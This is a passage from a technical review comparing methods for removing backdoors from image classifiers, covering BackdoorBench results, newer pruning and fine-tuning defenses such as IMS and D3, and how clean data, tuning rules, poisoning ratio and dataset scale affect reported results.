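A full grid would contain 138,240 runs, but the study reports 122,236. Three gaps account for roughly all of the difference (calculated). Neural Cleanse ran only on CIFAR-10 because its computation grows with the number of classes, I-BAU's code did not work with MobileNetV3-Large, and CLP uses no clean images, so its runs were not repeated with different samples of them. The overall results for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU therefore cover fewer settings than those for the other defenses.

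The same number of images per class is a very different share of each training set:

| Clean images per class | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 (0.04%) | 86 (0.2%) | 400 (0.4%) |
| 10 | 100 (0.2%) | 430 (1.1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| 100 | 1,000 (2%) | 4,300 (11%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| BackdoorBench's 5% budget | 2,500 | about 1,960 | 5,000 |

On CIFAR-10, even the largest set is less than half of BackdoorBench's budget. On Tiny ImageNet it is four times as large.

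### The test of progress

Dunnett and colleagues use FP as the baseline for pruning methods and FT as the baseline for fine-tuning methods. For each defense, they took the median ASR, accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and recovery difference ratio (RDR) over all settings. ARR reflects lost clean accuracy and RDR reflects poor recovery on triggered images, so lower is better on all three measures. A newer method counts as an improvement if it has lower medians than its baseline.

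No method passed on all three. The table gives the outcome for the 14 methods other than the baselines.

| Method | How it works | Result against its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Pruning, against FP** | | |
| ANP | Prunes neurons sensitive to weight changes | Similar, with more variable ASR and recovery |
| BNP | Prunes channels whose stored batch normalization statistics differ from those on clean images | Similar, with some very high ASRs |
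| CLP | Prunes channels that could react strongly to small input changes | Similar, with more variable accuracy loss |
| NPD | Adds a small layer that filters out suspicious channels | Similar, but no better on any measure |
| AWN | Learns a mask that resists a harmful change to the input | Little accuracy loss, but high ASR and poor recovery |
| RNP | Unlearns the clean task, then learns which filters to prune | Little accuracy loss, but high ASR and poor recovery |
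| MM-BD | Caps the activation of each channel | High ASR and poor recovery |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger, then repairs the model | Worse ASR and recovery |
| **Fine-tuning, against FT** | | |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes with temporary changes to large weights | Lower ASR and better recovery, but more accuracy loss |
| SAU | Trains against errors shared with the victim | Lower ASR and better recovery, but more accuracy loss |
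| NAD | Matches the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy | Similar, with more variable accuracy loss |
| PBE | Fine-tunes on adversarial examples with correct labels | Similar ASR and recovery, but more accuracy loss |
| FST | Resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old weights | Slightly lower ASR and accuracy loss, but worse recovery |
| I-BAU | Trains against one harmful change shared by all images | Worse on all three |

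FT-SAM and SAU also gave more consistent ASRs than FT. Dunnett and colleagues developed neither method, so their findings independently confirm part of the original results. However, both methods still often failed to restore the correct labels of triggered images.

ANP did better than AWN and RNP, two methods meant to improve on it. AWN, which its developers call AWM, was a response to ANP's poor results on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images. It replaces ANP's changes to the weights with a change to the input. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that AWN's settings may not transfer well between networks, because one of its penalties sums all the mask values without adjusting for network size.

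### What the medians look like

The 2024 study presents its medians in plots, but a later paper from the same group gives numbers for several of the methods. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new pruning method, IMS, and tested it on the same 288 scenarios. It also added three other recent defenses: NFT and FMP, which are pruning methods, and BTI-DBF, which uses pruning to help generate likely triggers and then fine-tunes the model on them.

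Each cell shows median ASR / ARR / RDR in percent.

| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 29.5 / 3.2 / 66.5 | 6.0 / 6.2 / 56.1 | 12.4 / 0.4 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 0.0 / 65.8 | 25.2 / 0.0 / 58.5 | 16.7 / 0.0 / 56.9 |
| AWN | 79.0 / 0.0 / 87.2 | 74.7 / 0.0 / 86.6 | 66.5 / 0.4 / 82.1 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 0.0 / 90.2 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 93.3 | 80.6 / 0.0 / 89.6 |
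| NFT | 48.6 / 8.6 / 75.0 | 52.0 / 3.8 / 70.3 | 34.5 / 1.4 / 59.0 |
| FMP | 76.7 / 5.4 / 90.5 | 59.0 / 3.3 / 80.6 | 32.0 / 0.4 / 55.7 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 17.3 / 38.9 | 4.7 / 9.8 / 28.5 | 4.2 / 6.5 / 21.2 |
| BTI-DBF | 4.6 / 26.0 / 56.4 | 2.4 / 14.7 / 45.2 | 1.9 / 7.8 / 24.4 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 19.0 / 55.3 | 4.8 / 3.6 / 33.7 | 3.3 / 0.0 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 23.5 / 57.7 | 2.0 / 11.6 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 37.1 |

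ANP has a lower ASR and RDR than AWN and RNP at every set size, including the small sets that AWN was supposed to handle. NFT and FMP, both from 2024, leave a higher median ASR than FP at every size. An ARR of zero in this table doesn't necessarily indicate a good defense, since AWN and RNP probably preserve accuracy because they change the victim model very little.

FT-SAM looks better here than in the overall test, with lower medians than FP on all three measures at 10 or 100 images per class. This did not count as progress in the 2024 test because FT-SAM was compared only with FT. FT-SAM's higher accuracy loss seems to come mainly from the smaller sets, since its median ARR falls from 19.0% with 2 images per class to 0.0% with 100.

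SAU's results show that a repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. With 100 images per class, SAU's median ASR is only 2.3%, but its median RDR is 37.1%. For a victim with 90% clean accuracy, an RDR of 37.1% means the repaired model labels about 57% of triggered images correctly. If ASR were 2.3% in the same model, about 41% of triggered images would receive a wrong label other than the attacker's.

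### Results with very few clean images

Dunnett and colleagues found that smaller clean sets generally hurt fine-tuning more than pruning. One likely reason is that a pruning mask has far fewer values to fit than a network has weights. The researchers point out that FT-SAM limits each temporary change to the weights but not how far the weights drift over many steps. It can therefore overfit the clean set and get worse on new images.

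*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) gives results for individual attacks with 2 clean images per class. Each cell shows average C-Acc / ASR in percent.

| Defense | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.55 / 94.22 | 92.08 / 99.63 |
| FT | 44.44 / 23.03 | 66.60 / 67.64 |
| FP | 82.51 / 55.73 | 88.16 / 99.20 |
| NAD | 57.24 / 45.97 | 69.42 / 65.26 |
| FT-SAM | 56.05 / 6.56 | 68.95 / 4.82 |
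| ANP | 83.87 / 15.16 | 84.17 / 36.88 |

FT-SAM lowered the ASR of both attacks far more than the other methods did, but clean accuracy fell by 34 points on BadNets and 23 on Blended, which would make the classifier unusable for most people. ANP kept most of the clean accuracy, but the Blended attack still succeeded on more than a third of triggered images.

FT lost even more accuracy than FT-SAM on both attacks, so FT-SAM's lower ASR does not always come with a greater loss of accuracy. FT's results also varied widely. On BadNets, its clean accuracy had a spread of ±22.79 points and its ASR a spread of ±33.76, so a single run at this size would be weak evidence of how well the method works.

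### Differences between attacks, networks and datasets

Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove. Their median ASRs after defense were higher than those of the other attacks, and results varied more for most defenses. BNP, for example, did well against BPP but had the worst results of the leading methods on Blended. FT-SAM and SAU were more consistent, though FT-SAM was weaker on Blended and SSBA, and SAU was weaker on SSBA and WaNet.

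More surprisingly, ASR and recovery varied widely on BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the eight attacks, for most defenses other than FT-SAM and SAU. Xu and colleagues' perfect record for FT, FP and NAD on BadNets came from one network, one dataset and one poisoning ratio. The 2024 study varied all three and used much smaller clean sets on CIFAR-10, which may explain the difference.

Attacks that change the trigger from image to image were generally easier to remove than attacks with a fixed trigger. SSBA, whose trigger also varies, was an exception.

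The choice of network affected most defenses other than SAU:

- CLP lost much more clean accuracy on EfficientNet-B3.
- ANP and NPD left higher ASRs on MobileNetV3-Large. BackdoorBench's 2022 results show the same weakness for ANP.
- FT-SAM had similar medians on all four networks, but its worst results differed. Where it had fewer large accuracy losses, it tended to have more high ASRs, and the reverse.

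Recovery generally got worse from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to Tiny ImageNet, though not for CLP or SAU. ANP, FT-SAM, NPD and SAU also left higher ASRs on the harder datasets. The poisoning ratio made less difference, although FT-SAM's ASR changed substantially when the attacker altered fewer images.

These results count against the common practice of finding a property that separates backdoored neurons from clean ones in a few backdoored models, then building a defense around it. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that none of the properties they examined holds for backdoors in general. They found a similar problem with methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. Methods that assume the trigger covers few pixels did not do noticeably better against small triggers, and methods that allow faint changes across the whole image still did poorly against the Blended and SSBA attacks.

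### How far the 2024 result can be trusted

The comparison is large, but its main conclusion depends on three choices.

Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's defaults, or the settings from each method's paper or code. This is realistic for ASR and recovery, which a defender can't check, but a defender can check clean accuracy and could stop fine-tuning early if it fell too far. The study may overstate how much accuracy such a defender would lose with FT-SAM or SAU. However, images used to check accuracy can't also be used for the repair.

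For most methods, a third of the settings use only two clean images per class, which is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10 that is 20 images, so each one changes measured accuracy by five points, and FP's rule for when to stop pruning becomes very crude. These settings suit someone who has almost no trusted data. The results with 100 images per class are more relevant to someone with BackdoorBench's 5% budget, at least on CIFAR-10.

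**Medians over mixed settings.** The median ASR and median ARR are calculated separately, so both can be good even when most runs are not. Suppose one run has an ASR and an ARR of 0%, a second has an ASR of 90% and an ARR of 0%, and a third has an ASR of 0% and an ARR of 50%. Both medians are 0%, but two of the three repairs are unacceptable. Counting the runs that meet limits on both ASR and accuracy would avoid this problem.

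Weak backdoors may also have lowered the median ASRs, since the study includes a 1% poisoning ratio and EfficientNet-B3.

AWN and RNP still performed poorly, with high attack success rates at every set size. The ranking of FT-SAM and SAU is less certain because it depends on how much clean data the defender has.

### Invertible pruning masks

IMS tries to make pruning as effective as FT-SAM and SAU. An ordinary pruning method looks only for neurons to remove. IMS also learns an inverse mask, which should keep the backdoor and remove neurons needed for clean images. Each channel has a mask value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1. The mask m and its inverse m̄ are

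m = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s σ(k(0.5 − a))

m̄ = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s σ(k(a − 0.5))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and k is 20. If s = 0 and a = 1, the mask keeps the channel and the inverse removes it. If s = 1, both keep it. This allows the clean task and the backdoor to share most of the network.

The method has three steps:

1. Learn masks that preserve the network's predictions on clean images, while the inverse masks disrupt them.
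2. For each clean image, search for a change that misleads the full network and the inverse-masked network in the same way. Since the inverse mask removes neurons needed for the clean task, the change is more likely to use the backdoor.
3. Adjust the masks so that the pruned network gives the changed image its original prediction, and repeat the search.

The third step trains the network to recover the right label, which probably helps IMS on RDR. With 2 images per class, IMS has a median RDR of 38.9%, compared with 55.3% for FT-SAM and 57.7% for SAU. It also loses slightly less clean accuracy than either, although its ASR is higher. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM has better medians than IMS on all three measures.

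IMS has a much lower attack success rate than fine-pruning and better recovery, but it loses more clean accuracy at every set size. Dunnett and colleagues say that IMS outperforms fine-pruning, though it would also fail the test in their 2024 study.

IMS also clearly failed in some tests. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it left a median ASR of 63.0% against BadNets even with 100 images per class. The ASR after pruning can also depend heavily on the weight of the penalty that limits pruning. In a test against Input-Aware on GTSRB, raising this weight from 10 to 15 increased ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%. All these results come from the group that developed IMS.

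### Moving away from the victim's weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, proposed D3, which pushes a model's weights away from their backdoored values. They fine-tuned models backdoored by four attacks, then moved the weights further along the straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones. ASR fell considerably, with little harm to performance on clean images.

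D3 turns this observation into an objective:

maximize d(w, w₀), subject to L(w) ≤ ε

Here w₀ is the victim's weights, d is a measure of distance, L is the loss on clean images and ε is the highest loss allowed. In practice, D3 measures distance only for selected layers, such as the last ones, to limit overfitting. It also restricts the size of these layers' weights, because scaling them up could increase the distance without changing any predictions.

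Wei and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that the victim model is at a minimum of the loss on triggered images. Moving a short distance from a minimum cannot lower the loss and usually raises it, but the loss may barely change in a flat direction, so distance alone does not guarantee removal. Their experiment used BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, the four attacks that BackdoorBench found in sharp regions. LF and SIG, which it found in flat regions, would have been a harder test of the explanation.

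Wei and colleagues report that D3 matched or often outperformed eight other defenses across seven attacks. Song and colleagues provide an independent test against older methods. They gave each defense 5% of the training set and averaged the results of up to three repairs of the same victim model. Each cell below shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, followed by the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

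| Dataset and attack | FT | FP | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 3.00 / −0.56 | 2.23 / 0.00 | 0.64 / −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 9.83 / +0.93 | 6.23 / +0.33 | 0.55 / +0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | Failed | 7.37 / +2.14 | 0.00 / +1.87 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 1.81 / −0.58 | 3.74 / −0.55 | 2.06 / −7.72 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 8.99 / +1.98 | 6.03 / −1.14 | 0.30 / −7.07 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Failed | 8.35 / +5.17 | 0.05 / +0.72 |
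| GTSRB, BadNets | 1.92 / +0.47 | 0.00 / +0.94 | 0.01 / +0.44 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 2.96 / +0.87 | 5.26 / +1.34 | 0.00 / +0.97 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | Failed | 0.39 / +1.75 | 0.00 / +1.42 |

D3 left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning in eight of the nine cases, but fine-pruning kept more clean accuracy in all nine. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, fine-tuning was better than D3 on both measures.

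Song and colleagues' selection rule favors methods that need careful tuning. For each method, they saved several versions of the repaired model and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. A real defender could not do this without knowing the trigger. "Failed" means that no version met the limit. The rule also does not reward ASRs further below 10%, so FT and FP might have reached lower ASRs with some loss of accuracy. The averages exclude failed repairs, which makes FT look better than it is, particularly on WaNet. The comparison does not include FT-SAM or SAU, so we cannot tell from it whether D3 improves on them.

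### TSBD, PGBD and other recent proposals

TSBD, short for two-stage backdoor defense, comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They found that the neurons whose weights change most when a network unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns triggered ones. A defender can therefore look for backdoor neurons without having any triggered images:

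1. Train a copy of the victim to fail on clean images, and record how much each weight changes.
2. Rank the neurons by the total change in their weights.
3. Return to the original victim, and set the most-changed weights in the highest-ranked neurons to zero.
4. Fine-tune the model on clean images, with a penalty on large gradients that should keep the backdoor from returning.

Lin and colleagues tested TSBD on eight attacks and three datasets, with 5% clean data and a default poisoning ratio of 10%. They report better overall results than recent defenses. However, they used much more clean data than the smallest sets in the 2024 benchmark contain, so their results do not show whether TSBD would avoid the accuracy losses that FT-SAM and SAU had with those sets.

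PGBD (*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, 2025) instead uses the network's internal responses. It calculates a typical response, or prototype, for each class, then fine-tunes the backdoored model with a penalty on movement toward the target class. The basic version identifies that class with Neural Cleanse, which is a serious weakness because Neural Cleanse's detector is unreliable. The paper also describes a version that does not need to know the target class.

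UPGP combines unlearning with a restriction on the direction of weight updates. Song and colleagues say this restriction should keep backdoor removal from interfering with the clean task. They describe TSBD, PGBD and UPGP but do not test them.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (June 2026) reports that methods designed to reconstruct triggers consistently left SIG and Narcissus, two attacks whose backdoor features overlap heavily with ordinary ones, with high ASRs. Its results suggest that some backdoors will remain difficult to remove even with such methods. The paper proposes its own alternative, BI-BAU, so its comparison also needs independent replication.

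Independence is a problem for D3 and TSBD as well. Shaokui Wei is an author of both papers, as well as BackdoorBench, FT-SAM and SAU. He probably knows how to run the older methods properly, but agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups. Song and colleagues did at least test D3 separately against FT and FP. A stronger test would compare all six recent proposals (IMS, D3, TSBD, PGBD, UPGP and BI-BAU) with FT-SAM and SAU on the same backdoored models, with the same clean images and without using ASR to choose the settings.

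## How much do the results depend on data, tuning and scale?

A defense can go from failure to success when one test condition changes. In BackdoorBench's 2022 results, for example, fine-tuning failed against SIG at a 5% poisoning ratio but succeeded at 10%. The source of the clean images, how researchers choose a defense's settings, and the dataset's size can also determine whether a defense appears to work.

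### Poisoning ratio

Wu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor is harder to remove when the attacker alters more images. Using PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each defense at five ratios of altered images, from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defense, ASR mostly rises with the ratio.

As the poisoning ratio increases, ASR after FT, FP, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rises and then falls sharply. It starts low because some attacks barely plant a backdoor at the lowest ratios. Wu and colleagues attribute the later fall to the victim model fitting the defender's clean images less well at higher ratios. In the LC example described earlier, the model's accuracy on those images was 99% at a 5% ratio but 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning changed its weights more at 10%.

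The ASR does not fall for every attack. In the 2022 edition, raising the poisoning ratio from 5% to 10% brought the ASR after fine-pruning below 1% on LC and Input-Aware, but it stayed above 98% on Blended and LF. The explanation for LC may not apply to Blended, because LC at 10% alters every image of the target class, while Blended spreads its altered images over many classes.

ANP and I-BAU hold up fairly well at all five poisoning ratios. Wu and colleagues suggest that more poisoning makes the backdoor more pronounced and therefore easier for these defenses to find. Against SIG, for example, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. In a plot of the network's internal features, triggered images still clustered together after ANP at 5% but had separated at 10%.

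For methods that filter the training set, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, the ASR mostly keeps rising with the ratio. A filter that misses a tenth of the altered images leaves 50 of 500, or 500 of 5,000. By the BadNets figures given earlier, 50 altered images plant practically no backdoor, while 500 give an ASR of about 75%. CLP follows the same trend, although it filters no images. Wu and colleagues think a higher ratio involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to prune them all without losing clean accuracy.

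Abad and colleagues obtained similar patterns on CIFAR-100. The table shows average C-Acc / ASR in percent over several attacks and four networks.

| Method | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.6 / 41.4 | 57.9 / 63.5 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 46.5 / 95.3 |
| NAD | 65.1 / 32.0 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 62.1 / 25.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.4 / 24.6 | 40.2 / 24.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 38.2 / 26.2 |

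NAD's average ASR may be lower at 5% partly because the average covers different attacks. The Narcissus attack can alter only images of the target class, so on CIFAR-100 it cannot reach ratios of 5% or 20%. Abad and colleagues found it among the hardest attacks to remove, so leaving it out would lower the average even if NAD worked no better. I-BAU's steady ASR is not a success because its clean accuracy is about 40%, while the same networks average about 80% without an attack or defense (calculated average).

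Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that attackers face a trade-off when choosing the ratio, because altering more images made a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. This seems to contradict the sharp fall in BackdoorBench, but they used other defenses and attacks, and the fall appears only near the top of BackdoorBench's range of ratios. For attacks like LC and SIG, fine-tuning looks much better in a comparison at 10% than in one at 5%.

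The same poisoning ratio can also mean very different numbers of altered images on different datasets. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reached an ASR of 80.1% on ImageNet-1K by altering 2,000 images, or 0.16% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images, too few for BadNets to plant a working backdoor. Comparisons across datasets should therefore give the number of altered images as well as the ratio.

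### Where the clean images come from

Most removal defenses need clean images, and benchmarks usually take them from the victim's own training set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested what happens when they come from elsewhere. They trained victims on 95% of the original training set. Each defense then received the same number of clean images, equal to 5% of the set, from one of these sources:

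- **Seen images:** unaltered images that the victim trained on, chosen with perfect knowledge of which images the attacker had altered.
- **Unseen images:** the 5% held back from training.
- **Synthetic images:** pictures from generative models.
- **Brightness-shifted images:** images with lighting changes that the victim had not met in training.
- **External images:** ImageNet photographs reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images, used only for CIFAR-10.

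Wei and colleagues ran FT, FT-SAM, FST, NAD, SAU, ANP and NPD against seven attacks at a 10% ratio, and repeated each experiment five times. Seen images preserved clean accuracy best for every defense. Synthetic, external and brightness-shifted images reduced it considerably, especially for methods based on fine-tuning. ANP and NPD were slightly less sensitive, which the researchers attribute to the small changes these methods make to the victim model.

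Defenses sometimes removed a backdoor when they used unseen images but not when they used seen ones, as with fine-tuning against the Blended attack. Wei and colleagues think that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored values. But where seen images already worked well, switching to unseen ones sometimes made the ASR more variable and could raise it.

This finding fits the explanation for the effect of the poisoning ratio. A victim model that classifies 99% of the defender's images correctly has almost certainly trained on them, because its accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images is only about 93%. It would misclassify several times as many unseen images from the same source, which would give fine-tuning more errors to correct. Part of fine-tuning's weakness in benchmarks may therefore come from using images the model has already trained on.

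According to Wei and colleagues, the studies that used seen images include BackdoorBench, the comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, and the papers that introduced NAD, ANP, FT-SAM and SAU. Someone who has only a downloaded model must use other images, so they will probably lose more clean accuracy than these studies report, and their ASR may differ.

Wei and colleagues also propose a remedy, guided input calibration (GIC), which uses the victim model to learn a transformation that makes the available images resemble its training data. They report substantial improvements across the different sources, but they were evaluating their own method. Calibration might also remove some of the unfamiliarity that helped fine-tuning against Blended.

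### Tuning with information that a defender lacks

ANP fails to remove the backdoor if its pruning threshold is too low, and removes neurons the network needs if the threshold is too high. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold using the ASR on the test set, a rule they call an oracle.

An invented example shows the advantage. Suppose that the victim has a clean accuracy of 92.5% and that three thresholds give these results:

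| Threshold | C-Acc | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 1% |

A researcher who can see both columns would choose 0.2, but a defender can see only C-Acc. A defender who accepts a loss of at most 1 point would choose 0.1, which leaves the backdoor working. One who prunes as much as possible within a limit of 7 points would choose 0.3 and lose 4 points more than necessary. A table that reports the result for 0.2 is therefore reporting a setting that neither defender had the information to choose.

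To measure how much using the attack success rate (ASR) helps, Xu and colleagues applied a threshold rule that doesn't use it. With this rule, ANP's accuracy loss on never-poisoned models trained with the BadNets recipe rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. They had predicted that the results would be within one point of those from the rule that uses ASR.

Choosing settings by ASR and reporting only the best one can also make an unreliable method look dependable by chance. Suppose random variation gives each setting a 20% chance of bringing the ASR below 5%. If a researcher tries ten settings and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

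Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense against BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, at a 5% poisoning ratio. The setting had little effect on ASR or clean accuracy for ABL and I-BAU, but strongly affected both for the pruning defenses ANP, CLP and EP. NAD was also sensitive on Blended. Choosing every method's setting by ASR would therefore help ANP much more than I-BAU.

Abad and colleagues avoided this problem by using the default settings in each method's official code. Under this rule, no method benefits from knowledge of the trigger, but a method whose defaults suit the test data has an advantage. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses as a result. They recommend that researchers who do tune their own method put the same effort into tuning its competitors.

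A fair rule for tuning could use clean accuracy alone. Researchers would set an acceptable drop in clean accuracy in advance, choose each method's setting on clean images, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) once at the end. If several settings met the limit, the rule wouldn't determine how strongly to repair the model, but this would be true for every method.

### The attack and the victim also have settings

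Attacks depend on their settings as much as defenses do. Wu and colleagues varied trigger strength and found large changes in ASR before any defense was applied. BPP, for example, became more effective when it reduced the color palette to fewer bits, and LC's ASR dropped considerably when its trigger amplitude fell below 0.2. Two studies can therefore use the same attack and poisoning ratio but start with backdoors of very different strength.

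The choice of images to alter also matters, especially at low ratios. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on a clean model's predictions. At a 1% ratio, the best results generally came from random selection and from choosing images whose two most likely classes had nearly equal probabilities. At 10%, most of the rules performed about equally. Random selection also makes ASR fluctuate between repeated attacks, so a comparison at a low ratio needs several attacked models.

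Even the victim's learning-rate schedule can change the outcome. BackdoorBench's standard recipe lowers the learning rate over 100 passes through the data, but its recipe for WaNet keeps the rate constant. When Xu and colleagues gave WaNet the standard schedule, the attack planted a strong backdoor in all 11 victims instead of eight. FT, FP and NAD then removed it in all 33 runs, compared with 21 of 24 under the constant rate. A constant rate also made removal less reliable in the BadNets results described earlier. Differences between the WaNet and BadNets results may therefore come partly from the training recipe rather than the trigger.

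### What defense papers usually test

Abad and colleagues examined 183 defense papers from 2018 to 2025. They took 181 from nine leading AI and security conferences and added fine-pruning and STRIP, two popular baselines published elsewhere. Over 73% of the defenses had results on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% had results on ImageNet-1K.

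The survey's conclusion gives a stronger version of the first figure, that 73% of defenses used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. The weaker version is safer to rely on, because the stronger one is hard to reconcile with the finding that most defenses were tested on three datasets.

Most papers used one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet, and one to five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Few papers tested clean-label attacks such as LC and SIG.

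Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense, tries to evade it, and is the most likely to defeat it. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures don't support the claim in their introduction that such tests are almost absent.

Developing and tuning a defense on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet can affect its design as well as its reported score. Its default settings may suit that dataset and architecture but fail on others.

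### From handwritten digits to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single adversarial perturbation that works on many images.

The number of defenses is 16 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction, probably because I-BAU and a detector called BAN share a row in the list of methods, which has 16 names in 15 rows. Thirteen methods have results for both ASR and clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN were used only to detect backdoors.

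Of those thirteen, only NAD and I-BAU belong to BackdoorBench's group of removal defenses. The experiments also left out plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP, FT-SAM and SAU, so they cover backdoor defense broadly but provide little direct evidence on removal.

The table shows average C-Acc / ASR in percent at a 1% poisoning ratio for eleven of the methods. The stages follow Abad and colleagues' classification.

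| Method | Stage | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | After training | 40.2 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 0.9 |
| AIBD | After training | 2.9 / 0.1 | Did not finish |
| BadExpert | After training | 82.1 / 73.9 | 76.8 / 57.3 |
| SCALE-UP | After training | 63.2 / 62.4 | 19.6 / 84.7 |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 57.9 / 63.5 | 16.0 / 84.6 |
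| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| CBD | During training | 59.9 / 46.0 | 32.7 / 27.8 |
| PDB | During training | 64.8 / 36.7 | Did not finish |
| MetaSift | Before training | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |
| Compatibility clustering | Before training | 68.5 / 65.7 | Did not finish |

MetaSift, which searches the poisoned training set for a clean subset, was the only method that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It failed on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 12.3%. A defense that works on a larger, harder dataset can therefore still fail on a smaller, easier one.

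On ImageNet-1K, the evidence on backdoor removal comes only from BadNets, Blended and WaNet. AdvDoor and Narcissus were also tested, but neither planted a useful backdoor. Before any defense, AdvDoor had an average ASR of at most 0.07% on each network, and Narcissus at most 1.72%.

NAD's result on ImageNet-1K looks like a collapsed classifier rather than a backdoor that resisted removal. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model would get by giving every image the same label if all 1,000 classes were equally common. The ASR was also 50.0% on models that had never been poisoned and so had no backdoor. Other average ASRs for NAD and a method called Reback are 42.9%, 57.1% and 62.5%, which match 3/7, 4/7 and 5/8. These values would arise if each run classified either all or none of the triggered images as the target class.

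This collapse could have a simple cause, such as a learning rate that suits small CIFAR-10 networks but is too high for ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues did not tune the settings, so their result shows that users cannot rely on NAD's default settings at this scale, but not that its approach must fail.

### Consistency across datasets and runs

Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defense's ASR changes between datasets when the other conditions stay the same. For one experiment repeated on m datasets, with ASRs a₁, …, aₘ and average ā, the deviation is

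(1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − ā|

The mean absolute difference score (MADS) is the average of this deviation over all experiments. ASRs of 0%, 0% and 30% average 10%, with a deviation of 13.3 points. Three ASRs of 90% have a deviation of 0, although the defense failed every time. A low MADS therefore means the results are consistent, whether they are good or bad.

Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had MADS scores near zero, but on ImageNet-1K the first two lost most of their clean accuracy and PDB did not produce a usable result. Abad and colleagues conclude that none of the methods protects dependably across datasets. MADS would be more useful alongside a similar score for clean accuracy.

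Results also varied with the type of network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defenses kept clean accuracy high on the convolutional networks but reduced it considerably on the vision transformer. Pruning methods that depend on batch normalization need to be redesigned for transformers, and other methods that rely on the structure of convolutional networks may too.

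Results varied even when no condition changed. Abad and colleagues repeated each defense ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and BadNets at a 0.5% ratio. Clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them, which a defender who watches only clean accuracy would not notice.

### Running time

Only about 5% of the surveyed papers reported how long the defense takes to run. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, not counting Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, which averages out to about an hour and a half per experiment. Run times varied widely, and the total excludes failed runs.

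Compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues attribute this to repeated optimization or to clustering many image features, both of which take much more computation on a large dataset. Some other runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Some defenses ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones and others ran slower, while spectral signatures and CBD took about the same time on both.

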